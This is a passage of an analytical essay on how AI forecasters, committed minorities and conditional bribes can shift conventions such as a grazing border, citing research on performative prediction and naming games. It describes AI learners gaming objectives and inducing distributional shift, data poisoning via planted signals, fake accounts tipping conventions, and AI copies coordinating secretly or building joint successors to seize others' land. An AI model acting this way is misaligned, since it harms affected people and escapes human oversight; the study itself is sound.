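| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The forecast of 1 is wrong about the total but has the lowest error per herder. It leads more herders to respect the line, which makes them more alike and easier to predict. The error per herder is 0.3 − 0.1f, so it falls as the forecast f rises.

In this case steering happens to help the boundary. Now suppose that only 20% of herders respect the line unconditionally, so the share who respect it is 0.2 + 0.5f. The accurate forecast is 0.4, but the error per herder is 0.2 + 0.1f, which is lowest when the forecast is 0. An AI that minimised this error would announce that nobody would respect the line, and respect would fall from 40% to 20%. The AI is rewarded when herders behave uniformly, whether they respect the line or ignore it.

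Perdomo and colleagues' own example has the same property. They imagine a coin whose bias depends on an observable feature, with strength μ, and on the model's prediction, with strength ε. The stable model estimates the strength of the resulting pattern at μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model estimates it at μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable estimate is 0.25 and the optimal one is 0.33. The optimal model exaggerates the pattern because doing so strengthens it.

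In the second valley example, respect falls to 0.1 if the forecast is below 0.4 and rises to 0.9 otherwise. This would happen if 10% of herders always respected the line, 10% never did, and the other 80% would respect it only if they heard a forecast of at least 0.4. Two forecasts are then accurate, 0.1 and 0.9. Both have a gap of zero and an error per herder of 0.09, and both are stable and optimal. The Dinka would have a working border with the 0.9 forecast and lose the south with the 0.1 forecast, but accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer either.

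When several forecasts would each come true if published, accuracy alone can't determine which one the AI publishes. The choice might depend on the AI's first forecast. An AI trained in another valley, where people took borders lightly, might start by forecasting respect at 0.35. Respect would collapse to 0.1 that year, the AI would correct its forecast to 0.1, and it would be right every year after that. An auditor would find one early mistake followed by perfect accuracy. The choice might also depend on the operator, who could have a slight interest in the south and follow it without ever publishing a false forecast.

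*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence them, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Requiring an AI to be truthful about a boundary is therefore not enough when the AI can choose which outcome its prediction will make true.

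The two populations differ in how closely their thresholds cluster. When thresholds are spread out, a bad forecast does limited damage, and the next few forecasts repair it. But if 80% of herders share the same threshold, a forecast just below it tips the whole group. Groups in laboratory experiments have sometimes tipped this way. Nobody can see the thresholds while the forecast stays high, so a border that 90% of people respect may be more fragile than one that 60% respect.

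Some responses to a forecast leave no stable prediction. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so a model that keeps being retrained would alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Border guards would behave roughly like this if they went home after every good forecast and turned out in force after every bad one.

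### An AI that learns where the line is

An AI that is supposed to respect boundaries has to find out where they are. For a conventional boundary, much of the evidence is how people behave, which is a problem if the AI's own conduct affects their behavior.

Suppose an AI manages the Nuer herds under an order never to graze land that the Dinka use. Each year it maps where Dinka cattle have been and grazes up to the edge. The Dinka find the machines alarming and keep their cattle back by a further 2% of the valley. The next map shows the line 2% further south, and the AI moves up to it. After ten years the Nuer's northern share has grown from 50% to 70%, even though every map was correct when the AI drew it and the AI never broke its order. Leaving aside the narrow strip that neither side uses, the Nuer now average 1.7 and the Dinka 1.3, where each had 1.5.

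Freezing the first map would prevent this drift, but the AI would then enforce an obsolete line if the two peoples later agreed on a new one. To avoid both problems, the AI would need to distinguish changes the Dinka chose from changes its own presence caused, and records of where the cattle went do not contain that information. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that an analyst can sometimes separate the two by recording the predictions along with the outcomes, for instance if the operator varied the predictions at random. If the predictions follow a fixed continuous rule, this method is not guaranteed to work.

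The drift in this story is accidental, but a learner can also have an incentive to cause drift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that do better when they change their own future data. Under ordinary training, such a learner may not act on this incentive. Krueger and colleagues found that it can learn to do so when training adds an outer loop that selects or adjusts learners by how well they perform over time. They proposed simple tests for this behaviour and a change to training meant to prevent it.

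In the first valley example, suppose a company tries different versions of its forecaster in separate valleys and keeps the one with the lowest error per herder. It will keep the version that always forecasts 1, even if nobody at the company intended to affect the border or programmed the forecaster to do so. In later work that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that this kind of feedback can encourage generative models to game their objectives, with harmful side effects that accuracy tests don't detect.

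People can steer a learner too. The survey includes a theorem about a group that makes up a share α of the population and agrees to attach a distinctive signal to its data, always paired with the label it wants the learner to adopt. If the signal occurs with frequency ξ in everybody else's data, and the learner fits the combined data as well as possible, the group succeeds with probability at least

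1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

Suppose 1% of the records come from herders who put red posts around land they consider closed, and such posts otherwise turn up in one record in a thousand. The learner will then treat red posts as marking closed land at least 90% of the time. A small organised group can therefore teach an AI where a boundary lies, which is encouraging for the weaker party. But this works only if the AI's goal is to fit the data. An AI whose goals would be served by gaining the land could detect the posts and disregard them.

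### Measuring the power to steer

The amount of steering an operator can do varies enormously, and computer scientists have proposed a way to measure it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, start with a set of people U and a set F of actions open to the operator, such as the algorithms it could deploy. For each person u, z(u) is some fact about them as things stand, and z_f(u) is what that fact would be if the operator took action f. Performative power is then

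P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over everyone in U. In words, it is the average change in people's behaviour under whichever available action would change it most.

In the first valley example, the fact is whether a herder respects the line, the actions are the possible forecasts, and the starting point is the accurate forecast of 0.6. A forecast of 0 has the largest effect, lowering respect from 0.6 to 0.3, so the AI's performative power is 0.3. In the second example, the starting forecast is 0.9, and any forecast below 0.4 lowers respect from 0.9 to 0.1, so the AI's performative power is 0.8.

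Hardt and colleagues proved that what an operator can gain by steering, beyond what it gains by learning from existing data, is at most a constant times P. An operator with no performative power has to take people as they are, like a small firm that has to accept the market price. They then worked out what P depends on, using a model in which people change their own data, at some cost, to get a favourable decision from a firm:

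- A monopoly can have a great deal of power, because people will bear costs up to the full value of its service to satisfy its algorithm. The power is greatest if the firm can tailor its decisions to each individual.
- Outside options reduce it. If s is how much better the firm's service is than the best alternative, and L is the most that people's data can move per unit of cost, then P is at most 2Ls. A firm no better than the alternative has no power at all.
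- Competition can eliminate it. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power is zero in a symmetric equilibrium.
- Collusion brings it back. Many firms that each have little power can have as much as a monopoly if they act together.

These results come from a stylised model of rational customers, and the result on competition also assumes that firms choose only actions that don't lose them money. The limits also depend on people being able to leave. A Dinka herder who distrusts one forecaster can listen to another, which is a good reason to want several, though they would be little help if they were all copies of one model. But he can't switch away from the only land registry in the valley, or from a neighbour's machines at the edge of his field.

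Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) tested the idea on search engines in *An engine not a camera*, a title borrowed from MacKenzie. The question came from a legal case that depended partly on how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging a page. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

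The researchers couldn't change Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension that changed the results pages people saw. It hid each page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement at random, and then showed the page. The extension could leave the results alone, swap two of the top three, hide advertisements and shopping boxes, or both swap and hide. It recorded the position of each click but never the search itself. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 volunteers produced 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded each person's first four days and the pages that the extension couldn't read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks.

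Google's top result got 43% of clicks when it appeared first and 24% when it appeared one place lower, a loss of about 44%. When it appeared two places lower, it lost more than half its clicks. On the 3.2% of searches where Google showed a shopping box, a one-place drop combined with boxes and advertisements reduced the top result's clicks by 66%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also considered a hypothetical shopping site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks in the top two. Under cautious assumptions, they estimated that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

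In every arrangement tested, the first result got the most clicks. The arrangements were therefore all close to performatively stable, and a search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would have found support for several different rankings. This partly resembles the valley with two accurate forecasts, but people's own preferences still had some effect, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than its rivals did when they were moved there.

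The volunteers were people the researchers could reach personally, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone, and the figures for Bing come from only about 600 searches, though the Commission's decision reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in Britain. A larger problem for studying boundaries is that the experiment assumes one search doesn't affect another. That is reasonable for clicks but false for a convention, where each person's conduct depends on what others do. If researchers privately gave a few herders a gloomy forecast, they would learn how those herders reacted, but not what would happen once the neighbours saw them leave. The effect on a boundary could be much larger than such a test showed, or the neighbours could carry on as before and bring the few back into line.

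People also lose almost nothing by clicking on a different link, whereas giving up a field is a large loss. The experiment shows that an operator can redirect a lot of behaviour through small changes in presentation that people apparently don't notice, but it doesn't show that anyone would give up land or a vote so easily.

### Do other people's reactions protect a boundary?

So far, people have mostly reacted to being steered in ways that suited the agent steering them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that a powerful AI should not expect this. They call an AI solipsistic if its designers treated the world, including other people and machines, as a fixed source of data. Once such an AI starts acting, those people and machines adapt to it, and the patterns it learned stop holding.

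They call this property self-undermining and give conditions for it. Suppose the other parties respond to the AI in their own best interest, their responses vary smoothly with what it does, the patterns it exploits depend on those parties behaving as before, and their adaptations hurt it. Exploiting a pattern harder then helps the AI directly but hurts it indirectly, through how the others adapt. If they respond strongly enough, the harm outweighs the benefit, and the AI does worse in the world even as it does better on historical data.

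There is a good deal of evidence that people and institutions adapt. Search engines and the companies that try to game their rankings have been adapting to each other for decades. Insurers that set premiums by monitoring driving have changed how people drive. Pricing algorithms that learn alongside each other can arrive at prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude.

Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that even a highly capable AI could predict these adaptations and plan around them. No historical data show what happens when such an AI operates at scale among people who know about it. People who expect an AI to predict them may change their behaviour for that reason. The number of combinations of beliefs, goals and procedures also grows too fast for anyone to model. Even if prediction succeeded, legitimacy would still be a problem, because open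 societies require that people can challenge important decisions through recognised procedures, and people resist or abandon arrangements they regard as illegitimate.

This may show only that a powerful agent can't choose where an equilibrium will settle, not that it can't shift one. Trivedi and colleagues do not claim that it can't, and they warn that deploying a powerful AI may tip a society into a worse equilibrium that is then difficult or impossible to leave. The self-undermining property is itself a kind of equilibrium shift. When others adapt until an old pattern no longer holds, the AI can no longer exploit that pattern, but people who relied on it for protection are also left without it.

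The second reading is closer, but the conditions don't always hold. Suppose the Nuer become strong enough to win 80% of fights. If the Dinka fight as before, a raid yields 1.2, more than the 1 the Nuer get by staying at home. If the Dinka respond by arming themselves until the Nuer win only 60%, a raid yields 0.4, and the Nuer have undermined themselves. But when the Nuer visibly commit to grazing everywhere, the Dinka adapt by leaving. That benefits the Nuer, so the fourth condition fails and the shift doesn't undermine itself. The Nuer can also predict where things will settle, since there are only two sides and the Dinka have only one sensible response.

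Reflexivity is a weaker obstacle to prediction than it looks. Perdomo's theorem implies that accurate prediction isn't impossible merely because predictions influence events. Trivedi and colleagues point to financial markets, where decades of modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts. But most of the many competing traders in a market have little performative power, and a trader big enough to start a crash can do so without knowing where prices will end up. Novelty and the number of possible combinations are more serious obstacles, and they probably rule out a detailed plan for reshaping a large society in one move.

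An agent may not need such a plan if it can proceed by trial and error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that deploy a model, watch how people respond, and use the result to choose the next one. Some of these methods are guaranteed to approach the optimal model, but only if people always respond to the same model in the same way, which is doubtful when they remember what happened last time. The guarantees are also of little use after a sudden, irreversible collapse. Trial and error suits small steps, such as moving a border by 2% a year, where the agent can stop or turn back as soon as the Dinka begin to resist.

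Legitimacy restrains agents that need other people's acceptance, as most do. If a government lost that acceptance, officials would stop carrying out its orders and citizens would stop paying taxes. But this restraint also depends on what people expect of one another and are prepared to do, so it can shift in the same ways as the boundary it is supposed to protect. An AI that could persuade people that a new border was fair would meet no resistance on grounds of legitimacy.

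The argument does show that shifting an equilibrium is often a gamble, which gives the weaker party some protection. A Nuer leader who had no idea whether the Dinka would give way to a commitment, and who took that ignorance seriously, might well leave the border alone. This uncertainty would not deter the solipsistic AI that Trivedi and colleagues describe, because its designers built it on the assumption that nobody would react.

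## Creating new conventions on purpose

An agent can make an equilibrium shift less risky by choosing the new convention in advance and giving people a reason to expect one another to adopt it. Suppose the Nuer want the border to follow a row of acacias some way south of the dry riverbed.

The Nuer could set a precedent. The next time two herds meet between the riverbed and the acacias, the Nuer herder could pay the Dinka herder a calf to leave, and make sure everyone hears who got the grass. The next pair to meet there would have an example to follow, and the acacias would start to become an alternative focal point to the riverbed. The Nuer could also commit first, by sending out herdsmen who can't turn back. They could have enough of their own people follow the new line unconditionally to make it easier for everyone else to join in. Or they could insure people against the main risk of switching,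 which is being the only one who does.

An AI that advises many people might be able to create a convention even without a precedent. If every herder asks a copy of the same model where the border runs, and they all get the acacias as the answer, the trees become the obvious border.

### How many committed people it takes

Most of the experimental evidence concerns committed minorities, meaning group members who keep to a new convention whatever the others do. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. The software repeatedly paired members at random, showed both the same photograph of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. They earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Nobody knew who their partner was or how big the group was.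 Each group soon settled on a single name, and then people working for the researchers began entering the same alternative every time.

Each of the five pairs of groups had one group with a committed minority below 25% and one with a minority of at least 25%. Every minority below 25% failed, including the largest, at 21%. By the end, an average of only 6% of the other members in those groups were using the new name. Every minority of 25% or more won over most of its group. Minorities of 25% to 27% persuaded 72% to 100% of the other members, and at 31% everyone adopted the new name. In one pair, a single extra committed person made the difference between failure and success. Ten groups is a small sample, but the results were very consistent.

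A quarter of the group is enough, even though a person who wants to match a random partner should switch only when more than half the group uses the new name. In Centola and colleagues' model, this happens because people judge from a limited number of recent encounters. Suppose everyone remembers the last 12 names they saw, uses whichever was more common, and tosses a coin to break ties. With a committed minority of 21%, about 1.5% of ordinary members will by chance have seen the new name often enough to use it. These temporary converts expose others to it, but their share levels off at about 2%. With a minority of 25%, just above the threshold of about 24%, the share of converts starts at 3.4% and grows until everyone has switched.

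In the same model, the tipping point rises with memory, from a little over 10% when people remember only four encounters to about 40% when they remember 100. Centola and colleagues therefore don't expect 25% to be universal. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a group predicted its tipping point, so a well-informed agent might be able to estimate that point before trying to change a convention.

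Recruiting a quarter of a population is hard for a human campaigner, but an AI operator could create enough fake accounts to reach that share. In an online forum with 300 real members, 100 fake accounts would make up 25% of the total. Centola and colleagues mention a similar case, in which the Chinese government pays people to steer discussions on social media. Fake accounts are less useful for taking land because they can't graze cattle on it, though a machine can.

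### Conventions among language models

The members of a group may themselves be AIs. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 copies of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, play the naming game. Each copy saw only its last five encounters. Its instructions described a two-player game, with 100 points for a match and a loss of 50 for a mismatch, and never mentioned a group. The copies still converged on one of ten letters without central coordination, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

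Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even when single copies showed no preference. When the researchers offered copies of Llama 3.1 (a model from Meta) only the letters Q and M, copies with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet all 40 groups settled on M. The bias came from how copies responded to their histories. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, copies chose Q only 45% of the time. This tilted choices towards M by the third encounter, which led to more matches on M until the whole group settled on it. Testing one AI at a time would therefore not have revealed which convention a population of them would adopt.

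Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed copies to groups that had already agreed. The table gives the smallest number of committed copies that overturned the agreement. The "stronger" letter is the one groups tend to settle on when they start without an agreement.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the stronger letter | To overturn the weaker letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
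| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter on their own. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers ran each setting at most ten times, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models may have been repeating social science they had read. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat it. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that this knowledge would make a group stick to its agreed letter, so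 it can't explain why committed minorities succeed in changing it. That seems right. The objection has more force against using such groups as stand-ins for people. Where AIs learned to follow a convention matters less to the question of whether someone could overturn it.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found even more variety among 12 other models. Ten of them reliably formed conventions. The smallest minority that could usually change a convention was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three, while two more resisted every minority up to 40%. The study also found that much of the agreement came from a shared prior preference for certain names. When each copy saw the list of names in its own random order, most models still converged but took roughly one and a half to two and a half times as long.

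Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the threshold for switching between every pair of conventions in a set. With a DeepSeek model, a committed 3% could move a group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. They also found that a minority too small to win directly could sometimes succeed in stages, by first establishing an intermediate convention. Fewer than 10% of the possible routes through one intermediate required less total commitment than the direct route, but an attacker needs only one such route. In the valley, the Nuer might propose shared grazing between the riverbed and the trees before claiming the strip outright, which could work even if the border had survived every direct challenge.

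In most of these experiments, any member could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends the work to groups whose members interact only with their neighbours in a network, which is closer to how herders or traders meet.

### People and AIs in the same group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people with language-model agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. The researchers did not tell the agents to push for anything.

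When agents made up 12.5% of the group, they mostly adapted to the people, and final agreement was 8% stronger than in all-human groups. When they made up a third, agreement was 23% weaker, and at half it was 14.5% weaker, because neither side fully adapted to the other. At three quarters, agreement recovered to slightly above the all-human level, but the groups adopted the agents' wording, using "triangle" and "square" where people had converged on words like "rabbit" and "sit". People in these groups said they agreed less with the final description than people in the groups with few agents did.

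The agents had this influence because their descriptions resembled one another from the start and changed less from round to round. A smaller model that couldn't keep its descriptions consistent had less effect. Unlike Centola's confederates, these agents were not committed to a particular convention, so ordinary AI participation could change a convention without anyone trying to.

When agents made up half of a group or less, people were less willing to copy a partner they believed to be an AI. When agents made up three quarters, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed, though each of those groups contained only six people and all the agents came from one family of models. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people shared a group with one bot and decided how much to contribute to a common pot. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated,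 but whether the bot was labelled as an AI did not. Labelling AIs may help slightly, but it seems a weak defence once most of the group has adopted a new convention.

### When some people lose by the change

Nobody is worse off because a group calls a face by one name instead of another. If the border moves to the acacias, the Dinka lose a strip of grazing. Here are the payoffs on that strip, with the Nuer's first:

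| | Dinka keep to the riverbed | Dinka accept the acacias |
|---|---|---|
| Nuer keep to the riverbed | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Nuer follow the acacias | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

As before, a Dinka herder does better by leaving once the Nuer are more likely than not to come, and a Nuer herder does better by following the acacias once more than half the Dinka give way. The tipping points are the same as in the naming game, even though the Dinka end up with 1 instead of 2.

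So the naming game is a better model of property than it first appears, at least for people who act alone and care only about these payoffs. But many people would also be attached to the old line. In Centola and colleagues' model, a committed minority could still replace the old convention when everyone else valued it twice as much as the new one. In the simplified version, where people remember 12 encounters, the minority would need to be about 43% of the group instead of 24%.

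The naming-game experiments no longer resemble the Dinka's situation when people can organise. The Dinka as a whole have a reason to resist together, appeal to outsiders and punish members who give way. People naming a face have no reason to do any of this, and none of the experiments gave the losing side these options.

### A promise that costs nothing if it works

Committed followers cost money to recruit or build. But an actor with enough money may be able to change a convention without spending any, by insuring people against being the only one to switch.

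Suppose that following a convention pays in proportion to how many others follow it, from 0 if nobody does to 1 if everybody does. Everyone follows the old convention and gets 1. Anyone who switched alone would get 0, so nobody does. A wealthy actor now promises to pay 1.1 to anyone who switches, but only if no more than half the group does. In a large group, where one person hardly affects the total, the payoffs are:

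| Share who switch | Staying with the old convention | Switching, without the promise | Switching, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the promise, switching is better in every row. When few people switch, the payment makes it worthwhile, and when many do, the new convention is worth joining anyway. Everyone therefore switches, so the condition for payment isn't met and the actor pays nothing. Without a conditional promise, the actor could pay people to switch one at a time, offering almost 1 to the first and less to each later one, but this would cost a quarter of a unit per member of the group.

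The trick also works when the new convention is worse for everyone. Suppose it is worth at most 0.6 to each person, even when everyone follows it. Switching without payment is then better only once more than 62.5% have switched, so the actor extends the promise of payment to cover any share up to 62.5%, which again makes switching best whatever the others do. Everyone switches, the actor still pays nothing, and each person ends up with 0.6 instead of 1.

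*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) applies the same idea to committees. Three neighbours own a green area, and a developer wants to buy it cheaply and build on it. The sale needs two votes out of three and would lose each neighbour, say, 100. The developer offers each of them a penny for voting yes, plus 100 if that vote turns out to be decisive. If the other two vote the same way, a neighbour's vote doesn't change the outcome, and a yes earns a penny. If the other two split, a yes causes the loss of 100, but the developer makes up the loss and adds the penny. All three neighbours therefore vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the sale approved for three pennies in bribes.

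Dal Bó shows that this works for a committee of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. If the vote must be unanimous, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer would have to compensate everybody in full. This is a strong argument for boundaries that nobody can move without the consent of each person they protect, as long as the same trick can't be used to change the rule requiring consent.

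Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) covers a much wider range of deals in which one party makes offers to many people and each person's acceptance affects the rest. In one case, a monopolist asks buyers to sign contracts that forbid them to buy from a rival. Each signature leaves the rival with fewer potential customers and makes it less likely to enter the market, which hurts the other buyers. A buyer who is sure the others' signatures will keep the rival out loses nothing by signing too.

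Segal also points out that some schemes work only if one person's refusal changes what happens to the whole group. If a few acceptances always get lost, these schemes fail in a large enough group, because a single refusal makes no difference. The 1.1 promise still works, since switching is best whether 99% or 100% of the others switch.

### What can defeat the promise

People may doubt that the actor will pay. Someone who expects nobody else to switch gains from switching only if the chance of being paid is above 91%. Promising more lowers that threshold, to 50% for a promise of 2. But if exactly half the group switched, a promise of 2 would cost 1 unit per member, as much as the whole group earns under the old convention. The actor spends nothing if the plan works, but it needs enough wealth for people to believe it could pay if the plan failed. Dal Bó assumes that the actor keeps its promises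 and suggests that a long-lived corporation might have a reputation to protect. The actor could also make its promise credible by leaving the money with a trusted third party.

The actor also has to know who switched and how many did. In the published version of *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2007) names the ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. This is one reason secret ballots can protect a committee. People can't easily keep secret where they graze their cattle or which currency they accept, so conventions will often lack this defence.

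A rival can make the promise expensive. Suppose a defender of the old convention promises 1.1 to anyone who stays if more than half leave. People now gain by doing the opposite of the majority, so the group hovers around an even split and one side or the other owes money to about half of it. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008), in *Vote Buying*, study this kind of contest, in which two parties bid for votes with advance payments or promises that depend on the result. Dal Bó agrees that a rival ends free capture, but adds that free capture can survive if making a counter-offer costs even a little. The weaker party may also have nobody rich enough to make one.

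Organised refusal is more likely to work. It requires a binding agreement, because if members only talk, switching is still best for each of them. If they agreed to fine anyone who switched, a fine just above 0.1 would be enough to keep the old convention in place against a promise of 1.1. If the actor promised more, the group would need a bigger fine. A well-organised group could also profit from the offer. If exactly half its members switched, they would get 1.6 each and the rest would get 0.5 each, so by pooling the money everyone would have 1.05, more than before.

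A collective refusal to sell votes has to come early. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the union leader Jimmy Hoffa. According to a witness, he tried to persuade jurors that he had already bought the jury. Someone who believes that the others have sold their votes thinks their own hardly matters and will sell it cheaply. An AI that could approach everyone on the same day would leave them very little time to organise a joint refusal.

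Personal disapproval protects a committee better than it protects a convention. If a neighbour would be ashamed to vote for the developer, the developer has to pay them enough to overcome that shame, whether or not their vote is decisive. But someone mildly ashamed to switch conventions will still switch without payment once everyone else has, because keeping the old convention alone is worse.

A law that forbids payments may never apply, because a successful promise never leads to a payment. The law has to forbid the offer itself, or stop courts from enforcing the promise so that people have reason to doubt it. Rules about equal treatment would not help much either. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies what happens when one party must offer everyone the same contract, but the 1.1 promise already meets that requirement.

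### When a new convention wrongs someone

The same methods can serve good ends. Flint and colleagues mention a study in Somalia of whether an intermediate practice could help people move away from the harmful norm of female genital cutting. Campaigners who recruited committed families, or insured them against the risks of stopping first, would be using the Nuer's methods for ordinary reform.

A new convention can be tested by asking whether people would choose it over the old one if they could decide together, without the promise. This is a better test than whether each person accepted the change freely. Every neighbour in Dal Bó's example votes yes without coercion, and everyone who moves to the convention worth 0.6 does so willingly, yet all of them would have preferred that nobody had made the offer.

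Even that isn't enough when the gains and losses fall on different people. If the Nuer outnumbered the Dinka, a joint vote might well approve the acacias. It then matters whether the losers had a rightful claim to what the old convention gave them. A slaveholder loses when a society stops treating people as property, but has no right to complain. If the Dinka do have a right to the strip, moving the border wrongs them unless they consent, and they would normally want compensation. In the payoff table, the Nuer gain 1 from the strip and the Dinka lose 1, so the Nuer would have a reason to move the border only if they could avoid compensating the Dinka in full.

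## Coordination among AI systems

In a Nash equilibrium, no party can gain by changing its conduct alone. A boundary that rests on such an equilibrium can still fail if two neighbours act together.

Suppose a third herding people, the newcomers, settles in the Sobat valley. The Nuer, the Dinka and the newcomers are equally strong, and each holds a pasture worth 1. If one people raids alone, the other two join forces against it, and the raider ends up with 0.5. If two raid together, the third can't stop them, so they split its pasture and hold 1.5 each. Nobody gains by raiding alone, so the three boundaries are a Nash equilibrium, but they fail if any two peoples agree to raid the third. A joint departure that benefits every member of the group making it is called a coalition deviation.

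### Two stricter tests

In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a test that covers groups as well as individuals. A pattern of behaviour σ is a strong equilibrium, in the definition that *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) gives, if for every group S and every joint alternative τ open to that group, at least one member i has

u_i(σ) ≥ u_i(τ_S, σ_−S),

where u_i is i's payoff and σ_−S means that everyone outside the group carries on as before. In words, every possible conspiracy contains somebody who wouldn't gain from it. The three pastures fail this test because the Nuer and the newcomers would both go from 1 to 1.5.

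If raiders can bargain over shares, no division of the valley is stable, because some group always holds land that the other two can take and divide between them. For example, after the Nuer and the newcomers have robbed the Dinka, the Dinka could offer the Nuer 2 of the valley's 3 units to change sides. The Nuer would gain half a unit and the Dinka would get back what they lost. But if the Dinka lost their ability to fight along with their pasture, they would have nothing to offer, and the robbery would be permanent.

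Many games have no strong equilibrium. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) also mentions a common criticism that the concept is too demanding because it assumes unlimited private communication among the players. That assumption is more realistic for AIs than for herders.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed a milder test in 1987. A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only those joint deviations that the deviating players would stick to. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) restates the definition, which starts with one-player games and builds up to larger ones. In a one-player game, the player must choose the best available strategy. In a larger game, a combination of strategies is self-enforcing if, whenever some players' strategies are held fixed, the other players' strategies are coalition-proof in the smaller game that remains. A self-enforcing combination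 is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing combination would make every player better off. According to *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024), this test suits players who can discuss their plans but can't make binding commitments.

Whether the boundaries between the three pastures are coalition-proof depends on what the raiders can do to each other. Suppose the Nuer could wait until the newcomers were away fighting the Dinka, and then seize the newcomers' pasture instead of helping. The Nuer would hold two pastures and the newcomers none. Each partner in a raid would then do better by betraying the other, and because both know this, they never start the raid. The Dinka are safe because their neighbours can't trust each other, so the boundaries are coalition-proof, though still not strong.

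The neighbours wouldn't need perfect trust to overcome this. A Nuer leader who intends to keep his side of the bargain gets 1.5 from marching if the newcomers keep theirs and 0 if they betray him, while staying at home gives him 1. He does better by marching if he thinks the chance that they will keep their side is more than two-thirds.

### Why AIs might trust one another

Two copies of the same model, given the same choice and the same information, will tend to make the same decision. If such copies lead the Nuer and the newcomers, neither can expect to betray a partner that keeps its word. Each can expect only that both will stay at home and get 1, both will raid and get 1.5, or both will betray each other and do worse. A copy that reasons this way would choose the raid without communicating with the other. A copy that considers only what its own choice causes would still choose betrayal,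 because its choice doesn't physically affect the other's. Cooperation between copies therefore also depends on how they reason about being identical.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan describes two parties in different galaxies who each do the other a favour because each reasons that the other will do the same. People who work on AI risk call this acausal coordination. Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, finds it plausible when one party knows the other well enough to simulate it. He doubts that it works between strangers, because anyone could imagine a stranger with any preferences. Copies of an AI are better placed to coordinate this way, although they become less alike as they acquire different instructions, memories and owners.

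AIs that are not copies might have other ways to establish trust. Assadi would like to run a potential business partner through a thousand simulated situations to see whether the partner would commit fraud, and an AI might be able to do this with another AI. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AIs might inspect each other's minds to check that they are honest, or redesign themselves so that others could verify their trustworthiness. It also suggests that two AIs might oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent their joint interests, or build a single successor that combines their goals.

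In the valley, a jointly built enforcer could make the agreement to raid self-enforcing by punishing betrayal. Betrayal yields 2 and keeping the bargain yields 1.5, so any penalty above 0.5 would be enough to deter it. A jointly built successor would go further, because it would leave nobody to betray. The companion paper argues that humans couldn't take part in such deals, because they could neither propose a trustworthy design of their own nor tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

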